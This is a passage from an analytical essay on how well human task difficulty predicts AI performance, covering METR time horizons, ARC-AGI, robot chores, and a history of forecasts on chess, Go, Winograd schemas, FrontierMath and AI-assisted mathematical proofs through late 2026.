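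3. They ran each model about eight times on each task, and an automatic check scored the result.
4. For each model, they fitted the S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time, which gives the model's time horizon.

METR mainly uses these horizons to track progress (they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025), but they only make sense if human time predicts machine failure. It did on these tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. A wide range makes a high figure more likely, just as height predicts age very well in a group that runs from babies to adults but hardly at all among adults.

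The slope of the curve, $\beta$ in the formula for the time horizon, averaged about 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. Each doubling of human time therefore multiplied the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. The slope also determines how much shorter the horizon becomes if we ask for 80% success instead of 50%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = 2^{-\ln 4/\beta} = 2^{-2.31} \approx \frac{1}{5}$$

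The formula implies that a model that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours should complete 80% of those that take about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Longer tasks may be harder for models simply because they contain more steps that can go wrong. Toby Ord examined this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model had the same small chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes would be $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, possibly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how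 hard they are for machines.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives direct evidence of such differences for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at some length mostly means that the model can do some tasks of that length but not others, and someone who knows only the human time can't tell which.

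### Where the software results are weaker

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a statistical method behind many standardised exams, to estimate how hard each task is for machines from which systems succeeded at it. They could then plot this difficulty against the time humans take.

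Machine difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on held-out tasks better when they allowed for this flat stretch than when they assumed a straight line, on all 12 of their measures. For most individual models, the improvement in prediction was within the margin of error.

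The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat stretch. The times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which make a task longer but not harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on these steps in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

Data on long tasks are also sparse. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the tasks have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate.

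A bigger problem with applying these results to real jobs is that the tasks are unusually tidy. A program can score them, the environment changes only when the model acts, no other people are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", and models did worse on the messier ones even when they took humans the same amount of time.

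The prediction also depends on whose time is measured. On a handful of repairs to METR's own software, maintainers were much faster than contractors. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A forecaster who asks an expert how long a task would take them may therefore expect too much from a model.

### The same test on other kinds of work

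METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted similar curves to existing benchmarks in other fields. The time people needed predicted models' success even better in programming contests than in METR's own tasks. For questions about videos, the length of the video predicted very little. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, since the question still concerns only a few moments in it. In freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do the work.

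Even where human time predicts machine success, tasks that take people equally long can be much harder for machines in one field than in another. In early 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* describes a benchmark of simple computer tasks that people typically finish in about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the leading systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find facts quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

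Gaps this large can hide a strong link completely. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in computer use, with METR's usual slope of 0.6 in both. Its success rates would be:

| Human time | Programming | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 3% |

Within either field, human time predicts machine difficulty very well. But a researcher who tested the model on two-minute computer tasks and 100-minute programming tasks would find 50% success on both and conclude that human time is unrelated to machine difficulty. A different choice of tasks could make the link look stronger than it is in either field.

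*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study so far, found a weak link between how long a task takes people and how well machines do it. The study tested 41 language models on written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept each answer without changes. 60% of the answers passed, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the pass rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. With METR's slope, the same increase would lower it from 60% to about 17%. In roughly half of the job families, length made no detectable difference.

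Some of this flatness probably comes from the method. The workers reported how long tasks take and nobody timed them, and errors in such reports make any relationship look weaker. The researchers also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save little time, which may have excluded many of the tasks that are hardest for machines. But these problems probably don't explain the whole difference from METR's result. Much office work takes a long time because there is a lot to write, and a language model can write a lot without having to get a long chain of steps right.

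Studies of short questions also have conflicting results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human measures of difficulty with how hard the same questions were for language models, and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores, but it compared scores on whole tasks, across only 19 combinations of task and language.

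Human and machine difficulty can match much more closely on averages over many questions than on single questions. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested garden-path sentences, which readers initially misread ("The horse raced past the barn fell" is a well-known example). When the researchers averaged results for each of six experimental conditions, the conditions that were hard for people were also hard for models of every size. On individual sentences, larger models matched people more closely than smaller ones did.

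People and models sometimes have trouble with the same item for unrelated reasons, and sometimes only one of them has trouble. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that agreement between human markers on short school answers did not predict how well language models agreed with them. People tend to disagree when the marking guide is vague, while children's spelling often causes models to make mistakes. A school therefore could not reliably use agreement among its teachers to choose which questions a machine should mark.

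### Mistakes on easy questions

A forecaster may reasonably expect a model that solves hard problems to also solve easy ones of the same kind. Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave problems in addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information to models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT series, and ranked the problems by how hard people would find them.

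The models tended to fail more often on problems that people find harder, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely on the models completely. Larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, improved mainly on the hard problems, so mistakes on easy ones persisted. They also gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided answering.

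Those models are several generations old. The newer models in *Artificial Effort* were perfect at addition, though they were tested on different sums, and they were still weak at counting zeros. Some of the mistakes on easy tasks have therefore gone, but users still can't assume that a model will do a task reliably just because people find it easy.

### Predicting success from rated demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the *Nature* paper, then tried to predict which questions a model would get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes each question with 19 numbers instead of one. Eighteen rate what the question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people think, on scales that start at 0 and have a top category of 5 or more. The nineteenth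 is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing.

One of the scales, called volume, follows the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so it is close to METR's measure. Rating volume separately lets researchers distinguish long tasks from difficult ones. For example, ten simple additions in one question take longer than one addition and give a model more chances to make a mistake, but they don't require better arithmetic. Another scale rates how unusual a task is, which should capture effects like GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers.

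Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, they asked five people to rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. The correlation between the agreed levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

The researchers defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. This applies the idea of a time horizon to one skill at a time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If a model has an ability of 2 in some skill and a question demands level 4, one would predict that the model will fail, however good it is at everything else.

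For each of 15 models, they then trained a simple statistical predictor that received only the 19 numbers and estimated whether the model would answer correctly. On familiar kinds of question, the predictor distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best methods that learn from the question's text. On tasks and benchmarks it had not seen, it did better than those methods. People can thus describe in ordinary terms much of what makes a question hard for a machine, as long as they use many scales instead of one.

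Forecasters can't use these predictors to see very far ahead, because each one learns from the past successes and failures of a single model. A company can use one to decide which questions to give a model it already has, but not to predict what next year's model will do. The available questions also don't cover the highest levels of difficulty. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 benchmark items on a related set of scales, and none reached level 5 on any of them. All the items required language, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2, which makes it hard to distinguish a good command of language from an excellent one.

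### Puzzles that people find easy

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet looked for tasks that differ in difficulty for people and machines. Each of his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and they vary from puzzle to puzzle so that memorising old ones helps little.

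In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues found that online volunteers solved about 64% of the puzzles in the harder public set on average, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of a hidden set. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the cost limit, and more with a far larger budget. By 2026, several models had scored about 98%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

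The foundation released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while leading language models scored in the low single digits. Less than a year later, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover what their moves do and what counts as winning. An AI's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. People can solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at release was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

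On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to a model and passes back its moves. The foundation uses this harness for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier results. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The gap shows how much measured difficulty can depend on the software around a model.

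The ARC-AGI puzzles show that some tasks are easy for people but hard for the machines of a given year. They can't show how common such tasks are, because the designers deliberately looked for them. Narayanan found the same selection problem in Moravec's paradox, and it is also why METR cautions that some visual puzzles of this kind may not represent economically valuable work. The puzzles have also been a poor guide to which tasks would remain hard. Someone who concluded in March 2026 that machines were years away from playing the ARC-AGI games would have been wrong within six months.

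### Household tasks for robots

Housework is the usual modern example of Moravec's paradox. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. The tasks include going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Nearly every adult can do these things, so human difficulty barely varies across the list and can't explain why a robot would manage one chore and not another.

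In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, reports its own attempt at the chores. It says its robot completed the gold-medal tasks in three events (the door, the key and the pan) and the silver-medal tasks in the other two. The robot could not do the remaining gold tasks as set, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules didn't allow.

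The robot was not reliable at these tasks. It succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, whereas people rarely fail at them. The company also changed some of the conditions. For example, the robot picked the key up from a table, but in Holson's version a person hands it over.

Physical Intelligence took a model it had already trained on a wide range of robot data and trained it further on examples of each chore, rather than programming the chores one by one. For most chores, it used less than nine hours of examples. An ordinary model trained on images and text failed at every chore when given the same examples. The company concludes that the paradox comes from missing data, because people write a great deal about mathematics online but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan. This agrees with Erdil's point that a shortage of training data can delay progress on a task. If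 the company is right, chores will become easier for robots as companies record more of them. Holson's ranking by difficulty may not hold for every robot, since the company thought making a peanut butter sandwich, a silver-medal task, was harder than using the key.

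## Recorded predictions about single problems, from chess to research mathematics

Anyone can check a dated prediction against what happened. Any reason the forecaster gave needs a separate check, because the reason can be sound when the date is wrong, and vice versa. Some of the best-known forecasters expected too much of machines and others too little.

### Chess

In a 1957 talk, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They were arguing from the recent success of the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw that searched for proofs by following rules of thumb. It soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, as Chauvet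 (2018) recounts in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*. Simon and Newell believed that people solve all kinds of problems with such rules, so they expected a program with good enough rules to manage chess as well as logic.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov about thirty years after their deadline. Their reasoning was also mistaken, because Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, whereas they had expected a strong program to consider a few well-chosen moves, as people do. The theorem they predicted also came late. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though not everyone would call the result important.

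The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had a better reason for his prediction. In 1957 he expected that machines based on his perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort images, would "ultimately" form concepts and translate languages. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron with one layer cannot compute some very simple functions, and most researchers lost interest in networks for years. Networks with many layers now translate well, so Rosenblatt had roughly the right method, but it took about sixty years to produce good translations.

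The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He wrote that AI had a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He argued that good chess players first sense which part of the board matters, using cues they are barely aware of, instead of counting out possible moves. In his view, a computer can only count, and the number of positions grows too fast. Dreyfus was right that no program would be champion by 1967, but that year he lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT program. He replied that he had described only the programs of 1965.

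Dreyfus's account of human players may well be correct, but he wrongly thought that a machine would need to play in the same way. Deep Blue won mainly by counting through possible moves. According to Chauvet, Dreyfus thought that work on games like chess and Go would succeed only with a new type of computer. He took the idea from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes the trained networks in AlphaGo reasonably well, although they run on ordinary digital chips.

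Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, linked chess to thought even more closely. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. After Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Psychologists have studied this kind of revision as the AI effect. Hofstadter still had a low opinion of machines, and in 2018 he published an essay on the shallowness of Google Translate. But in 2023, after using newer language models, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

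### Translation and common sense

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers to work on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether "pen" means a writing instrument or a small enclosure for children. Grammar and the nearby words don't settle this. Readers can tell because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. A machine would need such knowledge for every text, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving it a universal encyclopedia was absurd.

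Bar-Hillel's prediction looked right for decades, because translation programs kept getting sentences like this wrong. Language models now translate the story correctly. Bar-Hillel was right that the sentence requires knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Levy and Murnane made the same assumption about the left turn. A model's success on this one sentence is weak evidence, however, because the sentence is so famous that the answer appears in many training texts.

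In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test with many such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the system has to identify what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a system shouldn't be able to answer both by noticing which words tend to occur together. Levesque and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern argued that if a machine answered such questions correctly, it would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person.

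In 2018 a system scored 57.1% on the original 285 Winograd schema examples, where guessing gives 50%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls this the first result better than chance. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa that had been trained further on problems of the same kind reached 90.1%.

Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote a review of the episode, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but did not conclude that machines had common sense. They now wrote only that the sentences "seem to require" commonsense knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* likewise attributes the machines' success to weaknesses that a system can exploit without humanlike intelligence.

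This may be right, since even a careful writer can leave clues in the wording. But the designers had said in advance what a pass would mean, and changed their minds only after a machine passed. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the models had picked up some common sense from text. High scores on the old sentences fit both views, so testing the models on new sentences with fewer clues would help decide between them.

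### Go

Shortly after Deep Blue's win in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, and he guessed ten years, adding that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016.

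People who expected a long wait for a strong Go program usually gave two reasons. Go has too many possible moves for a search like Deep Blue's, and nobody could write a formula to judge which side is ahead. Both reasons were true, but they applied only to hand-written programs, and AlphaGo relied on trained networks.

It is hard to tell how many experts held these views. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. One had heard only of a prediction, made shortly before 2015, that Go would take ten or more years. Another had expected Go to be among the last things machines mastered before they reached general intelligence, and became "far more worried" when a machine beat top players.

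### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The best language models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed some of the problems and called them "extremely challenging", according to Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica report. He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real expert would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software. Epoch also published his prediction that the problems would resist AI for at least several years, partly because a model would have almost nothing to learn from, perhaps a dozen relevant papers for a given problem.

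Others were impressed that the machines had solved anything. A participant in an online discussion kept by the Lean community (2024), whose members write proofs that computers can check, thought even 2% was very good. The same person wrote that an AI with a very high score would be like one that could beat the best humans at Go.

The physicist and mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, remembers a general feeling at the launch that the problems would be safe from machines for years and that machines would not score above 5%. He wrote this two years later and dates the launch to December, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a comment from the time. He says scores were between 10% and 25% within months.

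The top of that range was disputed. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that it emerged after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch and OpenAI said that a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best score in September 2025 was still only 24.83%, by GPT-5.

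By then Epoch had added a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Professors and postdocs wrote them as short research projects, and thirty of the writers, including Yang-Hui He, met in Berkeley in May 2025 to work on them. Judges awarded a prize based partly on which problem they expected to "resist AI solution the longest", according to Epoch AI. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

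| Date | Best result on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | close to zero |
| October 2025 | about 10% |
| May 2026 | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | about 90% |
| September 2026 | AI has solved every problem at least once |

The 48% comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system that solved 23 of 48 problems with no limit on computation. Yang-Hui He gives the figures for 2025 and for the summer of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in September and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding many errors, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable. But the corrections had far too small an effect to explain the rise from almost no problems solved to almost all of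 them.

It took less than two years rather than the "several years" Tao had predicted, and about fourteen months rather than the "decades" Epoch had mentioned, though Epoch had said only that some problems might take that long. Tao was probably right that few papers are relevant to each problem, but developers got around this shortage by training models on other mathematics with answers a computer could check, and then letting them work much longer on each question. The models could also run calculations in ordinary mathematical software.

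The benchmark's format helped them. Every answer has to be a single exact number, so a computer can check it immediately and nobody has to read a proof. This made it possible to test models on hundreds of problems. The format also left out the part of research in which mathematicians have to convince each other.

### Research mathematics written by AI

People have since announced AI solutions to previously unsolved problems, and outsiders have checked some of these solutions much more thoroughly than others.

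The firmest results are those that people can follow. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians studied the argument, and one of them, Will Sawin, improved on it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, announced that July, is an explicit formula, so others can check it by calculation. The two-dimensional case is still open.

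Longer proofs usually come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The computer checks only the proof of the statement somebody typed in, so people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the famous problem and not an easier one.

The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

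1. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and it compiled without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the library's statement.
4. Several independently written programs accepted the proof.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published four days later, said that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement. The community's certificate describes such a check, so it is the better source on this point. The Hindustan Times report also quotes James Maynard of Oxford, an expert on prime numbers, as 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct. No person has read all of it, and Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid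 equations*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will consider one only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

The evidence is less clear for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this can happen. In its proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. The Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen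 thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but they had not released a data file that others need to check a key step.

OpenAI also claims to have proved half of a prize problem about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Five outside physicists that OpenAI chose accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean statement corresponds to the problem. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which the company had not published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

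The hundreds of solutions that OpenAI released on 6 October are the hardest to judge as a group. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is very roughly one group for every eleven problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

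Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that a group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group did not endorse them. Engadget also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who says that until others can use the model, he would treat any claim that a single AI agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified. So a result from this release may be true even though OpenAI's account of how the machine found it remains unconfirmed.

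### Arguing from solved problems

Forecasts like Simon and Newell's often have the same form:

1. Machines have solved problem A.
2. Problem B is hard for the same reason as A.
3. So machines will soon solve B.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which people rarely test. Those who expected computers to win at every game after Deep Blue could point out that in both chess and Go, two players take turns and can see the whole board. But a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Counting pieces also gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but not at Go. The premise was false, and computers needed another 19 years and a different method to win at Go.

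Go was a better guide to some video games than to others. In 2019, about three years after AlphaGo's success, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and no turns. Much like AlphaGo, it learned from human games and then by playing against versions of itself, but it didn't search through future moves. StarCraft was thus hard partly for the same reason as Go.

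Video games are too varied to all be hard for machines for the same reason. Other games had given a different result even before AlphaGo. In 2015 DeepMind described a network that played many old Atari games as well as a human tester but scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things right before earning any points. Ten years after AlphaGo, the leading models at first failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they couldn't practise millions of times each beforehand.

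Mathematicians had good reasons to doubt that AI's success in contests would carry over to research. After AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics professor explained in a Scientific American essay (reposted by Today Headline as *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*) why she was not worried. She wrote that a research problem can take years, rather than the hours an Olympiad problem takes, and that the chatbots she had tried were usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the cutting edge. She also quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own Olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

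The unit distance conjecture was disproved nine months later. Buzzard's remark is true of people, because a young medallist still has years of reading to do. But developers train a language model on much of the literature before it is given an Olympiad problem. According to Yang-Hui He, the disproof used methods from a part of number theory that specialists in the problem did not usually use. Inferring a long delay from Buzzard's experience would have been human projection. Research and contest problems also shared a source of progress, since a computer can check a Lean proof of either.

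Optimistic claims can also go too far. Yang-Hui He concludes from the Tier 4 scores that AI can solve a well-defined "generic research problem" 90% of the time. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested that claim more directly by giving five AI systems 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other systems solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that neither people nor machines had solved, so the low score doesn't contradict the earlier successes. But it means that a model can solve nearly every research exercise with a known answer and still fail at nearly all of a selection of hard open problems.

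A second set of open problems gives a milder result. Experts graded 49 of them in advance by how important a solution would be. Yang-Hui He gives the numbers solved by the autumn of 2026:

| Grade | Solved | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 | 33% |

AI working alone solved five of these ten and people working with AI solved the other five. The more important problems were not clearly harder to solve, but one more success or failure in the last two rows would change this finding.

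Some people now extend the argument from mathematics to everything else. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that almost nobody was considering that models might go through every discipline as they had gone through mathematics. That follows only if other disciplines are hard for the same reason, and most of them have no automatic checker like Lean. Progress differs even in software, where programmers can test much of the work automatically. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while a rival model led on its software index.

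### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel called a related mistake the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus later took up the idea. People commit it when they treat any improvement in a program, however small, as progress along a single line to general intelligence. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

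The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's first fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is treating a narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody had described as a step, or a first step, towards something much more general. She agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk she gave under the same title as her paper, in which she also warned against projecting human traits onto machines and against "wishful mnemonics", such as saying that a program "reads" when it only extracts information from a text.

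Of her examples, Deep Blue's chess search and Watson's methods led to little beyond their own tasks. GPT-3 has a much better claim to have been a step towards general intelligence, since developers built its far more capable successors in broadly the same way, by training networks to predict text. That doesn't prove that the successors will reach general intelligence. But an observer in 2021 who dismissed GPT-3 because people had made the same claim about Deep Blue would not have expected such capable successors.

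The monkey comparison also assumes what it is meant to prove. We know that climbing trees can't reach the moon because trees end, but people usually disagree about whether an AI method has a similar limit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised another problem. If general intelligence needs three abilities and machines gain them one at a time, a machine with two would still fail at many ordinary things, and people would think it was far from the goal when it lacked only one ability.

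Mitchell's warning still applies to anyone who claims, without giving a reason, that the method that solved one problem will solve the next. People who expect each success to end in disappointment need a reason just as much. In 2018 Chauvet described a thirty-year cycle, based on two earlier rounds, in which dramatic successes led to criticism and unexpected difficulties. A reader who took this as a forecast would have expected trouble just as language models began to improve quickly.

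In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy also extrapolated from two cases. He reasoned that because machines had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He says that mathematicians took this prediction as a joke and that it now looks too cautious. The prediction has held up well, but two cases were weak evidence for it.

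### The least impressive feat

Yudkowsky's essay describes a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the *least* impressive thing they were very confident machines could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more hesitantly than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was confident that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%.

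Yudkowsky concluded that the experts had no model of future progress at all, not even a poor one. The story only partly supports him. It is one man's recollection, and even someone with a good model might hesitate, because the question requires finding the exact limit of what is safe to rule out. The Winograd forecast also seems to have come true, though only just. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecast had about a year left to run, and systems reached 90% in 2019.

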